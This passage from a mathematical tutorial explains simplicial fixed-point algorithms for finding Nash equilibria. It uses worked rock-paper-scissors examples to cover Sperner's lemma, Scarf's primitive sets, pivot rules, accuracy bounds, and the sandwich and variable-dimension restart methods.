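The label of x is the index of the first coordinate that f reduces. Such a coordinate exists whenever x is not a fixed point. If f reduced none, then f_i(x) ≥ x_i for every i. Since the coordinates of x and of f(x) both sum to 1, no coordinate could be larger in f(x) without another being smaller, so all of them would be equal and x would be fixed.

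A point with x_i = 0 never gets label i, because f_i(x) cannot be below 0. The corner where only x_i is positive must therefore get label i. On the side of the triangle between corners 1 and 2, where x₃ = 0, only labels 1 and 2 can occur.

If a grid point is an exact fixed point, the program can stop and return it. If the point still needs a label, the convention is to use the smallest i with x_i > 0, so that no point with x_i = 0 gets label i. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is a grid point whenever D is a multiple of 3, and this convention gives it label 1. For D = 4, the equilibrium falls between grid points, so the convention is not needed.

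For the example game, f is Nash's map B. Take the grid point (1, 1, 2), which is the mixed strategy x = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The deviation payoffs are

- rock: x₃ - x₂ = 1/4
- paper: x₁ - x₃ = -1/4
- scissors: x₂ - x₁ = 0

The average payoff is 0, so only rock has a gain, and G = 1/4. The map gives

B(x) = (1/4 + 1/4, 1/4, 1/2)/(5/4) = (2/5, 1/5, 2/5)

Coordinate 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.4, while coordinate 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Coordinate 3 also falls, but the label is the smallest index among the coordinates that fall, so it is 2.

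The grid point (2, 0, 2) lies on the boundary, at x = (1/2, 0, 1/2). The deviation payoffs are 1/2 for rock, 0 for paper and -1/2 for scissors, so G = 1/2 and

B(x) = (1/2 + 1/2, 0, 1/2)/(3/2) = (2/3, 0, 1/3)

Coordinate 1 rises, coordinate 2 stays at 0 and coordinate 3 falls, so the label is 3. The same calculation gives all 15 labels:

| Grid point (D = 4) | B(x) | Coordinates reduced | Label |
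|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0) | (3/7, 4/7, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 1, 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 1, 3 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 2) | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 3, 0) | (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1) | (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) | 2, 3 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 3) | (4/7, 0, 3/7) | 3 | 3 |
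| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3/7, 4/7) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 2) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 3) | (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) | 2, 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 4) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 3 | 3 |

Arranged as a triangle, with the rock corner at the top, paper at the bottom left and scissors at the bottom right, the labels are

```
        1
       1 1
      1 1 3
     1 1 2 3
    2 2 2 2 3
```

Exactly one of the 16 cells has all three labels. Its corners are (2, 1, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 2), with labels 1, 3 and 2. The equilibrium lies outside this cell, at the centre of a neighbouring cell whose corners (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have labels 1, 1 and 2.

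### Other labelling rules

Choosing the smallest i is only a way to break ties. The proof of Brouwer's theorem in *Around Sperner lemma* (Musin, 2014) allows any coordinate that the map reduces. *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games* (McKelvey and McLennan, 1996) uses the coordinate that the map reduces most, as does gameanalysis. In the example, this rule changes the label of (1, 2, 1) to 2 and that of (1, 1, 2) to 3, so the central cell becomes the completely labelled one. The central cell is a better answer here, but both rules satisfy the boundary condition that the method needs.

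If each point is labelled by the coordinate with the largest reduction, all coordinates tie at an exact fixed point because none of them changes. A careless tie-break could then select a coordinate that is 0. The gameanalysis code prevents this by adding 1 to the change in every coordinate that is 0, so that its change is never the smallest.

Scarf's original rule was nearly the opposite, allowing a point to get label i if f did *not* reduce coordinate i. Ivanov points out that Scarf's argument and the usual one each fail with the other's rule. In the example, the corner (4, 0, 0) could not get label 1 under Scarf's rule, because B reduces coordinate 1 there. This does not break Scarf's argument, because his primitive sets may have fewer than n points. The sides of the simplex make up for the missing labels, since a coordinate that is 0 can only rise or stay the same.

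### Sperner's lemma

The example has one completely labelled cell, and a result from topology guarantees that there is always at least one.

**Sperner's lemma.** In any triangulation of a simplex with n corners, if every corner of every cell has a label from 1 to n and no point with x_i = 0 has label i, then the number of completely labelled cells is odd.

The number of completely labelled cells is odd, so at least one exists. For n = 2, the simplex is an interval whose ends have labels 1 and 2. The label therefore changes an odd number of times from one end to the other, and each change happens in a completely labelled cell. The search for a fixed point of cos t in the first section relied on this case. For larger n, following paths from cell to cell proves the lemma and finds a completely labelled cell.

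Emanuel Sperner published the argument in 1928 in a paper about dimension. Ivanov (2019) notes in *The lemmas of Alexander and Sperner* that Sperner's paper proves the lemma without stating it separately. Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz stated it in 1929 and derived Brouwer's theorem from it. About two years before Sperner's paper, James Alexander had proved a closely related lemma that gives a stronger count. In a triangle whose corners 1, 2, 3 run anticlockwise, the completely labelled cells with anticlockwise labels outnumber those with clockwise labels by exactly one.

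The lemma needs the boundary condition. Without it we could give every point label 1, and no cell would be completely labelled. Even one forbidden label can leave no completely labelled cell. In the example, the point (2, 0, 2) has x₂ = 0, so it may have label 1 or 3 but not 2. If we change its label from 3 to 2, no completely labelled cell remains. Changing it to 1, which is allowed, only moves the completely labelled cell to the neighbouring triangle with corners (2, 0, 2), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 3).

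For labels that come from a map, the condition holds because the map sends every point of the simplex to a point in the simplex. A map that shifted every point by the same amount, lowering x₁ and raising x₂, would give every point label 1 and have no fixed point. But it would push the points with x₁ = 0 out of the simplex, so it would violate the condition, and Brouwer's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

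### Why a completely labelled cell is useful

In a completely labelled cell, each coordinate has a corner where the map does not increase it. If the cell is small, the change in each coordinate is nearly the same throughout the cell, by continuity, so no coordinate increases by much anywhere in it. Since the changes sum to 0, no coordinate decreases by much either, and every point of the cell is an approximate fixed point.

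The accuracy of the approximation depends on the size of the cell. At D = 4 the sides are about 0.35 long, and B still moves the centre of the completely labelled cell, (5/12, 1/6, 5/12), by about 0.15. The regret at the centre is 1/4. A good approximation requires a finer grid. Musin also warns against inferring too much from the number of completely labelled cells, since several of them may approach the same fixed point.

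On a small grid, we can label every point and inspect every cell, as in the table. *Decision-oriented joint optimization of evidence fusion based on event-conditioned credibility* (2025) describes an exhaustive search of this kind on a Kuhn triangulation, for a map that combines evidence from different sources. The search then keeps the candidate point that the map moves least. With millions of grid points, this takes a lot of computation, and the boundary labels don't help narrow down the search. *Criticality in Sperner's Lemma* (2023) proves that for any cell in any triangulation of a triangle, there is a valid labelling in which that cell is the only completely labelled one.

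## Following the path to a completely labelled cell

Scarf's method avoids the exhaustive search by computing labels only for the corners it meets on a path from the boundary.

### Doors

A door is a cell face whose n-1 corners carry exactly the labels 1 to n-1. In a triangle, it is a side with label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other.

Suppose we have just entered a cell through a door. The only new corner is the one opposite the door, and we compute its label.

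- If the label is n, the cell has all n labels and the search stops.
- Otherwise the label is some k below n, and one corner of the door already has label k. We drop that older corner. The new corner and the rest of the door again carry the labels 1 to n-1, so they form another door, and we cross it into the next cell.

Each cell on the path therefore costs one new label, which means one evaluation of the map.

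### The pivot rule

To cross a door, a program needs the corner on the other side, which it can calculate from the current cell.

The n-1 moves that build a cell, each shifting one unit to the next coordinate, put its corners in an order. One more move, which shifts a unit from coordinate n back to coordinate 1, leads from the last corner to the base point, so the corners form a closed loop. Let v be the corner to drop, and let u and w be the corners just before and after it in the loop. The corner that replaces v is

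u + w - v

Going from u to w through the new corner makes the same two moves as going through v, but in the opposite order. The new corner replaces v in the loop, and nothing else changes. Jansen and Louter use this rule for the regular grid in *An Efficient Way of Programming Eaves' Fixed Point Algorithm*, a 1977 report with a Fortran program.

With three actions, the other two corners are always the neighbours, so the rule reflects v through the midpoint of the door. With more actions the order matters. For four actions and D = 4, one cell has the corners

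(2, 1, 1, 0) → (1, 2, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 2, 0) → (1, 1, 1, 1)

Dropping (1, 2, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 2, 0) - (1, 2, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2, 0). The calculation does not use the corner (1, 1, 1, 1).

The rule also shows when a door is on the boundary, because u + w - v then has a negative coordinate. Around the loop, each coordinate rises by 1 in one move and falls by 1 in another, so it takes only two neighbouring values within a cell. The result u + w - v can therefore have a negative coordinate only if that coordinate is 1 at v and 0 at every other corner. The door then lies on a side of the simplex, with no cell beyond it.

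### Tracing the example

The labels for rock-paper-scissors at D = 4 were

```
        1
       1 1
      1 1 3
     1 1 2 3
    2 2 2 2 3
```

The left side, where x₃ = 0, runs from the rock corner at the top to the paper corner at the bottom. Its labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, so its only door joins (1, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0). From there the path goes through six cells:

| Cell | Door crossed | New corner | Label | Corner dropped |
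|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 1) | 2 | (0, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | (1, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | 2 | (0, 3, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 5 | (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2, 1) |
| 6 | (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | 3 | none |

The search visits 6 of the 16 cells. It reads 11 of the 15 labels, five on the left side to find the door and six more along the path.

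Cell 5, the central cell, contains the equilibrium but lacks label 3, so the path passes through it and stops in the next cell. This could not happen with two actions, because a completely labelled interval always contains a fixed point. With three or more actions, a completely labelled cell need not contain one, and Yannakakis (2008) notes in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that the final cell may even lie far from every fixed point.

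The labelling rule affects where the path stops. If each point instead gets the number of the coordinate that the map reduces most, the door on the left side joins (2, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The path then adds (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and ends in its third cell, the central one, after seven labels have been computed.

### Why the path must end

A cell that has a door has n-1 corners with the labels 1 to n-1. If the remaining corner has label n, there is only one door, because removing any other corner would leave label n in the face. If the remaining corner repeats a label k, there are exactly two doors, one for each of the two corners with label k that we could remove. No cell has more than two doors, so after the path enters a cell through one door, there is at most one way to continue.

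The path cannot return to a cell either. If it did, there would be a first cell that it visits twice. The path has already used both of that cell's doors, so it would have to come back through one of them. A boundary door has no cell on its other side, and an interior door leads from a neighbour that the path has already visited. The path would therefore have repeated that neighbour earlier, which contradicts the choice of the first repeated cell.

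There are finitely many cells, so the path must end, either in a completely labelled cell or at a door on the boundary. Points with x_i = 0 never have label i, so a side with x_i = 0 can contain a door only if i = n. In the example, the left side has only one door, which the path has already used, so the path must end in a completely labelled cell.

The same facts prove Sperner's lemma. Count the pairs made up of a cell and one of its doors. If c cells are completely labelled and a cells have two doors, there are c + 2a pairs. Every interior door belongs to two cells and every boundary door to one, so with g interior doors and b boundary doors,

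c + 2a = b + 2g

Therefore, c and b are both odd or both even. In the example, both sides equal 1 + 2·5.

The boundary doors all lie on the side where x_n = 0, and they are exactly the completely labelled cells of that side, which uses only the labels 1 to n-1. So b is the number of completely labelled cells in a simplex with one action fewer. We can repeat the argument until we reach a single corner, where the count is 1, so c is odd. In *Fixed point theory*, Border does the same sum by treating cells and boundary doors as the nodes of a graph and adding up the number of links at each node.

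### Finding the first door

The induction in this proof also shows how to find the first door. A door on the side x_n = 0 is a completely labelled cell of that side, so we can look for it with the same algorithm and one coordinate fewer. That search needs a door on the part of the side where x_{n-1} is also 0, and so on down to the corner (D, 0, …, 0), which always has label 1. In the example, we walk down the left side from the rock corner until label 2 appears.

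A completely labelled cell on a face is a door into the face of the next higher dimension. If the cell has m corners, its last corner in the original order is also the smallest in dictionary order. Moving one unit of this corner from coordinate m to coordinate m+1 gives the new corner. For the door between (1, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0), the new corner is (0, 3, 1).

One complication remains. The side x_n = 0 can have several doors, and a path that starts at one of them may come back out at another. At D = 3, for example, the boundary condition allows the labels

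```
      1
     2 1
    1 1 3
   2 2 3 3
```

The left side has three doors. The path from the top door crosses three cells and reaches the door between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), where the pivot rule gives (2, 2, -1). We are back on the left side, in an interval with labels 2 and 1, so we continue the earlier search along that side. Dropping the corner with label 2 leads to (0, 3, 0), which has label 2. The interval from (1, 2, 0) to (0, 3, 0) is another door, and the path from it reaches the completely labelled cell after three more cells.

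The following program handles moves in both directions. The variable m is the number of coordinates in use, and "before" and "after" refer to the order around the loop of corners. With only two corners, each is both before and after the other.

```
new = (D, 0, ..., 0);  corners = [new];  m = 1

repeat:
    k = label of new
    if k = m:                       # labels 1 to m are all present
        if m = n: return corners
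        last = smallest corner in dictionary order
        new = last, with one unit moved from coordinate m to m+1
        insert new after last;  m = m + 1
    else:
        old = the other corner with label k
        new = before(old) + after(old) - old
        while new has a negative coordinate:   # door on the boundary
            remove old;  m = m - 1
            old = the corner with label m
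            new = before(old) + after(old) - old
        put new in the place of old
```

The program stores at most n corners at a time, however fine the grid is. It never repeats a cell, but it can reach the same grid point twice, as it does with (1, 1, 1) in the D = 3 example. Saving computed labels is therefore worthwhile when the map is slow to evaluate.

Ivanov proves that this combined search always succeeds. He joins the paths on all the faces into one graph, in which every node has one or two links. The only nodes with one link are the starting corner and the completely labelled cells. The path from the starting corner has to end at another node with one link, which must be a completely labelled cell. Paths join any other completely labelled cells in pairs, so the search from this corner never reaches them.

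The numbering of the actions is arbitrary, but changing it changes the path. In the D = 4 example, if we use doors with labels 2 and 3 instead, the path starts on the bottom side, between (0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 4), and passes through four cells. With labels 1 and 3, it starts on the right side and passes through only two. All three paths end in the same cell because this example has only one completely labelled cell. When there are several, different numberings can lead to different ones.

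We can also avoid the separate searches on the faces by adding a layer of artificial cells around the simplex, as Ivanov does to prove Sperner's lemma without induction. We add n artificial corners and give corner i the label i+1, except that corner n gets label 1. We then join each face of the simplex to the artificial corners i for which coordinate i is 0 on that face.

No artificial cell can have all n labels. If its grid points all have zeros in a set Z of coordinates, none of their labels is in Z, so the artificial corners would need to have every label in Z. But their labels are the numbers in Z shifted by one around a circle of n numbers, and shifting only part of the circle by one never gives the same set of numbers.

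We start at the only door on the outside of the layer. In the D = 4 example, the path enters at the paper corner, adds (1, 3, 0) and then crosses into the triangle. We read only two labels on the left side instead of five, and eight labels in total. We read fewer labels here because the path starts at a different corner. With other labels, using the layer could be slower. Methods that start at a chosen point inside the simplex came later.

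### Scarf's primitive sets

Scarf's original algorithm follows the same kind of path but uses no triangulation. It works with any finite list of points in the simplex, provided that no two points share a value in any coordinate, or that a fixed rule breaks such ties. It also uses the sides of the simplex, where side i is the set of points with x_i = 0.

A primitive set has n members, each a point or a side, with at least one point. Each member gives a lower bound for a different coordinate. A point gives its own value of that coordinate, and side i gives 0 for coordinate i. These bounds define a smaller simplex with sides parallel to those of the original. The set is primitive if all its points lie in this smaller simplex and no point of the list lies in the simplex's interior.

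Side i has label i. Scarf's rule for points gives label i to a point only if the map does not reduce coordinate i. Choosing the smallest such i, Nash's map for rock-paper-scissors gives these labels to four points:

| Point | B(x) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.40, 0.53, 0.07) | 2 |
| q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.23, 0.46, 0.31) | 3 |
| r = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) | 1 |
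| s = (0.15, 0.25, 0.6) | (0.34, 0.17, 0.48) | 1 |

The search starts with sides 2 and 3 and p, the point with the largest first coordinate. No point in the list has x₁ above 0.6, so these three form a primitive set. Sides 2 and 3 have labels 2 and 3, and p also has label 2, so the search removes side 2.

The replacement step then finds a new member to take its place. It raises the bound that the departing member supplied until the bound meets another member of the set, which now supplies this bound instead of its old one. The step then lowers that member's old bound until it meets a point of the list that lies strictly inside all the other bounds, or until it reaches the side of the simplex.

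In the example, the bound on x₂ rises from 0 to 0.3, where it meets p. The bound on x₁, which p previously set, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, where it meets q. The set is now p, q and side 3, with labels 2, 3 and 3, so side 3 leaves. The bound on x₃ rises to 0.1, again at p, and the bound on x₂ falls to 0.2, where it meets r. Since r has label 1, all three labels are present and the search stops. The final triangle consists of the points with x₁ ≥ 0.3, x₂ ≥ 0.2 and x₃ ≥ 0.1, and in this case it contains the equilibrium.

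After a member leaves the set, exactly one other member can replace it. The exception is removing p from the starting set, which leaves only sides. The argument about doors therefore also applies, and the search cannot branch or repeat a set. It needs no preliminary search on a face, because the sides supply the missing labels from the beginning.

**Scarf's combinatorial theorem.** If each point in a nonempty finite list of points in the simplex is given an arbitrary label from 1 to n, and each side i is given the label i, then at least one primitive set carries all n labels.

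The theorem puts no condition on the labels of points near the boundary. Ivanov also proves that the number of such sets is odd. He replaces the coordinates with n rankings of a finite set, so the theorem does not depend on geometry.

To get an approximate fixed point from the theorem, we need a dense list so that the smaller simplex is small. If a point supplies label i, the map doesn't reduce coordinate i at that point. If side i supplies the label, coordinate i is close to 0 throughout the smaller simplex and cannot fall by much. By continuity, no coordinate falls by much anywhere in the smaller simplex, so every point in it is an approximate fixed point, just as in a small completely labelled cell.

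Petri and Voorneveld found a similar theorem while studying Lloyd Shapley and Scarf's model of people who rank indivisible goods. Ivanov (2017), in *Beyond Sperner's lemma*, restates their proof using cells and faces. Suppose we rank the items of a finite set in several ways and attach one of the rankings to each item. Then there is a nonempty group of items such that no item stands above the group's lowest member in every ranking attached to the group. The proof ends with the equation e + 2f = 1 + 2g, where e is the number of solutions. This is the door count with exactly one door on the boundary.

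Primitive sets do not generally form a triangulation. The simplices spanned by their points can overlap, as they do in examples Scarf constructed. The path argument still works, because it requires only that each face with n-1 corners belong to exactly two cells, apart from a known start. Kuhn recognized that primitive sets have this property, which topologists had already studied in pseudomanifolds, and used it to connect Scarf's theorem with Sperner's lemma. On the regular grid, with suitable tie-breaking, the primitive sets that contain no sides are the cells of the Kuhn triangulation, and the replacement step becomes the pivot rule u + w - v.

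### The debt to Lemke and Howson

Lemke and Howson's algorithm for two-player games gave Scarf the argument that a path with at most two exits per node cannot cycle. As Yannakakis describes it, the algorithm labels a strategy profile with every action that is either unused or a best reply to the other player's strategy. A profile with all the labels is an equilibrium because every action in use is a best reply. The algorithm starts from an artificial profile that lacks one label and follows a path on which each position has one step forward and one step back.

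Ivanov quotes Scarf as calling his own algorithm "intimately related to the procedure described by Lemke". Scarf also wrote that Sperner's lemma suggests no way to find an approximate fixed point except exhaustive search. Ivanov disagrees, because the classical proof already counts pairs of cells and doors, and linking the members of each pair produces the path. In 1967 Daniel Cohen published a proof of Sperner's lemma that follows such paths, though only for one step of the induction at a time.

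Scarf's theorem on primitive sets was itself a by-product of his earlier work in game theory. For that work he needed labels that are vectors instead of single numbers. Jansen and Louter describe how this version computes fixed points, and report Scarf's view that it is generally more efficient. Each point x away from the boundary gets the vector

f(x) - x + (1, 1, …, 1)

and side i gets the vector with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. The search looks for a primitive set whose vectors give (1, 1, …, 1) when we multiply them by suitable nonnegative weights and add them up. It alternates between replacement steps, which bring in a new point, and pivots from linear programming, which determine the member that leaves.

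Suppose every member of the final set is a point away from the boundary. The coordinates of each vector sum to n, as do those of (1, 1, …, 1), so the weights sum to 1. Subtracting (1, 1, …, 1) from both sides shows that the weighted average of the movements f(x) - x is exactly 0. The same weighted average of the points is a natural estimate of the fixed point.

At D = 4, Nash's map moves the corners of the central cell by

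- (-0.10, 0.15, -0.05) at (2, 1, 1)
- (-0.05, -0.10, 0.15) at (1, 2, 1)
- (0.15, -0.05, -0.10) at (1, 1, 2)

These movements sum to 0, so the central cell passes the test with equal weights, and the average of its corners is exactly the equilibrium. The cell where the path stopped under numerical labels fails the same test when we use this vector formula at all its corners. The map moves (2, 0, 2) by (1/6, 0, -1/6), which leaves x₂ unchanged, so the other two corners' movements in x₂ must cancel each other. This requires three times as much weight on (1, 1, 2) as on (2, 1, 1). The movements then cannot all cancel, because x₁ rises on average whatever weight we put on (2, 0, 2).

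## How accurate the answer is and how refinement improves it

The path ends in a completely labelled cell, which need not contain a fixed point. The accuracy of the answer depends on how far the map can move a point in this cell, and how much regret a movement of that size allows.

### How far the map moves a point of the final cell

We measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f for this distance, so that points a distance d apart have images at most Ld apart. Let δ be the diameter of the cell, which is 1/D on the regular grid because each coordinate takes only two neighbouring values at the cell's vertices.

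Take any point x in a completely labelled cell. For each i, some corner w has label i, so f_i(w) ≤ w_i. Going from w to x changes f_i by at most Lδ and coordinate i by at most δ, so

f_i(x) - x_i ≤ (L + 1)δ

No coordinate can therefore rise by more than (L + 1)δ. Since the changes sum to 0, a coordinate can fall by at most the total rise of the other n-1, which gives

|f_i(x) - x_i| ≤ (n - 1)(L + 1)δ

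In *Simplicial Fixed Point Algorithms* (1980), van der Laan proves this using the variation of f over a cell instead of Lδ. Haake and Su prove a similar bound for the centre of the final cell in their algorithm.

For rock-paper-scissors, Nash's map has L = 7/3. It changes fastest near the equilibrium, at points where two actions have gains. With n = 3 the bound is 20/(3D). The following table compares it with what the map does at the centre of the final cell, when we label each point with the smallest coordinate that the map reduces:

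| D | Bound on the change in any coordinate | Largest actual change | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.117 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

The bound is useless at D = 4 because no probability can change by more than 1. The actual movement is 5 to 14 times smaller than the bound. Doubling D does not always reduce the regret immediately, as the rows for D = 8 and D = 16 show.

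### From a small movement to a small regret

Nash's map B moves x to a strategy that earns Σ g_a²/(1 + G) more against opponents who keep to x, where g_a is the gain of action a and G is the sum of the gains. We can also write this improvement as the sum of each change in probability times the payoff of that action:

Σ g_a²/(1 + G) = Σ (B_a(x) - x_a) u_a

The changes in probability sum to 0, so subtracting the same constant from every payoff leaves the right-hand side as it is. Suppose all payoffs lie in a range of length U, and subtract the midpoint of the range. Every payoff is then at most U/2 in size. If the map changes no coordinate by more than η, the right-hand side is at most nηU/2. Regret is the largest gain, so its square is at most the sum of the squared gains, and

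regret² ≤ η(1 + G)nU/2

The final cell for D = 4 has its centre at (5/12, 2/12, 5/12). At that point, η is 0.117, G is 0.25 and U is 2. The bound on regret is 0.66, and the actual regret is 0.25.

The bound shrinks like the square root of η, and some games attain it. One example is a game in which one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. If z is the probability of the worse action, the regret is z, but Nash's map changes each probability by only z²/(1 + z). At z = 0.01, the regret is 0.01 and each probability changes by about 0.0001.

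The relation is better when some action c without a gain has a substantial probability. The map reduces that probability by exactly x_c G/(1 + G). This reduction is at most η, and regret is at most G, so

regret ≤ η(1 + G)/x_c

Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, x_c is about 1/3, so regret is at most about three times the movement. The square root matters only when every action without a gain has low probability, as in the game with the dominant action.

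Combining the general bounds gives a weak guarantee before the search starts. In rock-paper-scissors, G is at most 1, so the squared regret is at most 40/D. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 from this bound requires D = 400,000. Computing the deviation payoffs at the point the search returns is far more useful, because it gives that point's exact regret.

### Nearly fixed points and points near a fixed point

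Yannakakis calls x a weak approximation if f(x) is close to x, and a strong approximation if x is close to a true fixed point. A completely labelled cell guarantees only a weak approximation.

The graph of a map on an interval shows the difference. Let

f(t) = t + (0.9 - t)((t - 0.2)² + 0.001)

for t between 0 and 1. Its fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal, and the height of the graph above the diagonal is f(t) - t:

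| t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) - t | 0.037 | 0.0007 | 0.036 | 0 | -0.064 |

The graph almost touches the diagonal at 0.2, rises away from it, and crosses it only at 0.9. The point 0.2 is therefore a weak approximation with η = 0.001, although it is 0.7 away from the only fixed point.

Labels ensure that the answer is near a fixed point on an interval, but not in a triangle. McKelvey and McLennan explain why no method that relies only on continuity and a finite number of values can do better. After such a method stops, we can continuously distort the simplex so that every evaluated point and its image stay in place while the fixed points move almost anywhere. The distorted map has the same values at the evaluated points, so the method would have stopped at the same place. On an interval, the distortion cannot move a fixed point past an evaluated point, but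 in a triangle it can move the fixed point around it.

In games, too, strategies can have low regret but be far from any equilibrium. If action 1 always earns 0.001 more than action 2, always playing action 2 has a regret of only 0.001, but the only equilibrium is always to play action 1. This difference is harmless to someone who wants a strategy that nobody can improve on by much, but it is a serious error for someone predicting what players do in equilibrium. Computing strong approximations, which must be close to an actual equilibrium, belongs to a separate complexity class, FIXP, for games with three or more players.

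For some maps, we can bound the distance from the answer to a fixed point. If f is a contraction that multiplies distances by at most q < 1, a point that f moves by η is at most η/(1 - q) from the fixed point. In rock-paper-scissors with both players using the same strategy, a regret of ε means that no two probabilities differ by more than 2ε. Each of the three deviation payoffs is the difference between two probabilities. These payoffs sum to 0 and none exceeds ε, so none is below -2ε.

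If a map has Lipschitz constant L, it moves any point within distance d of a fixed point by at most (L + 1)d.

As D grows without limit, the final cells approach fixed points in the sense that any sequence of them has a subsequence converging to a fixed point x. For each i, the corners with label i in that subsequence also converge to x, so f_i(x) ≤ x_i by continuity. The coordinates of f(x) and x have the same sum, so f(x) = x. But we can't tell from this argument which grids belong to the subsequence or how close any particular cell is to a fixed point. McKelvey and McLennan suggest that one could use the fact that a game's payoffs are polynomials to test whether a candidate is near an actual equilibrium, but in 1996 they knew of no work on such a test.

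### Why starting again from the boundary wastes work

We rarely know in advance which D will give a small enough regret, so it is natural to try a coarse grid first, check the regret, and refine the grid if necessary. But the basic method must start each search at a corner of the simplex, so it cannot use the answer from the previous grid.

In rock-paper-scissors, the search from the rock corner computes 11 labels for D = 4, 23 for D = 8 and 45 for D = 16. The number of labels roughly doubles each time D doubles because the path has to cross every layer of cells between the boundary and the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Most of these labels are for strategies that the coarse search had already passed.

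Two kinds of algorithm avoid this. Restart methods begin a new search on the finer grid at a point chosen by the user, usually the answer from the previous grid. Deformation methods follow a single path through finer and finer grids.

### The sandwich method

Orin Merrill developed the first restart method in the early 1970s for maps on unbounded regions. Kuhn and MacKinnon (1975), in *Sandwich method for finding fixed points*, rediscovered it for maps on the simplex.

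The method adds one more coordinate, which places the real grid between two artificial layers:

- In the starting layer, the extra coordinate is 0 and the other n coordinates sum to D + 1. A point gets the label of the coordinate in which it exceeds the chosen starting point v by the most, with ties going to the smallest index.
- In the middle layer, the extra coordinate is 1 and the others sum to D. These are the real grid points, with labels from the map.
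- In the last layer, the extra coordinate is 2. Every point gets the additional label n + 1.

Adding one unit to each coordinate of v in turn gives n points of the starting layer, which carry the labels 1 to n. They form the only face of the starting layer with all n labels, so the search starts there. It adds v as the first new corner and then works as before, but with one more dimension. When it adds a corner in the last layer, the other n corners all lie in the real grid and carry all n labels.

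For example, suppose the search with D = 4 has ended and we want to continue with D = 8. The centre of the final cell corresponds to (3⅓, 1⅓, 3⅓), and (4, 1, 3) is one of the three nearest grid points. Starting there, the method takes the following steps, with the extra coordinate left out:

| New corner | Layer | Label | Corner dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 3) | middle | 3 | (4, 1, 4) |
| (4, 2, 2) | middle | 1 | (5, 1, 3) |
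| (3, 2, 3) | middle | 2 | (4, 2, 3) |
| (3, 2, 2) | last | 4 | none |

It evaluates the map three times, compared with 23 times for the search from the rock corner, and finds the same cell.

Like the basic method, the sandwich method always ends in a completely labelled cell, because the starting face is the only outside face the path can cross. This cell is not guaranteed to be near v or to have smaller regret. The program stores one cell as a base point and an order of moves, along with the labels of its n + 1 corners and the point v. The gameanalysis package implements the method this way, and its documentation recommends running it several times on successively finer grids, starting each run from the previous result.

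The artificial points don't require evaluating the map, but they lengthen the path. Van der Laan estimates that a typical search visits about as many artificial points as real grid points.

### Restarting without an extra dimension

Van der Laan and Talman removed the artificial layers in *A restart algorithm for computing fixed points without an extra dimension* (1979). Their variable-dimension method starts from the single grid point v and adds a dimension each time it finds a new label.

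Each label i has a direction, which moves one unit from coordinate i to coordinate i + 1, or to coordinate 1 if i = n. If v has label i, the method moves from v in direction i until it finds a second label j. It then searches the two-dimensional region that can be reached from v by moves in directions i and j, crossing sides whose ends have these two labels. A third label adds a third direction, and so on until all n labels are present.

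With D = 8 and v = (4, 1, 3), the label of v is 3. Moving a unit from coordinate 3 to coordinate 1 gives (5, 1, 2), with label 1. This is a new label, so the method also moves a unit from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, which gives (4, 2, 2). Its label is 1 again, so the pivot rule replaces (5, 1, 2) with (3, 2, 3), which has label 2. All three labels are now present after four evaluations.

The search also drops a dimension when its next step would leave the current region through the edge. It removes one direction and continues along the edge. The program must therefore store the number of moves in each direction between v and the base point of the current simplex, along with the usual order of moves and the labels. It never stores more than n corners.

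Every simplex on the path has at most two neighbours, and the starting point has only one, so the method cannot cycle. Van der Laan also shows that the boundary condition on the labels keeps every step inside the simplex. The search therefore reaches a completely labelled cell from any starting grid point. The same idea extends to a simplotope, where each player has a separate simplex.

The path can be long even when it starts near the answer. If we continue the example to D = 16, the grid points nearest the last cell's centre are (8, 3, 5), (7, 4, 5) and (7, 3, 6). The variable-dimension method needs four evaluations from (7, 3, 6), but 24 from (8, 3, 5), because every point along the first direction has label 1 until the path reaches the side of the triangle. The sandwich method needs four from (8, 3, 5).

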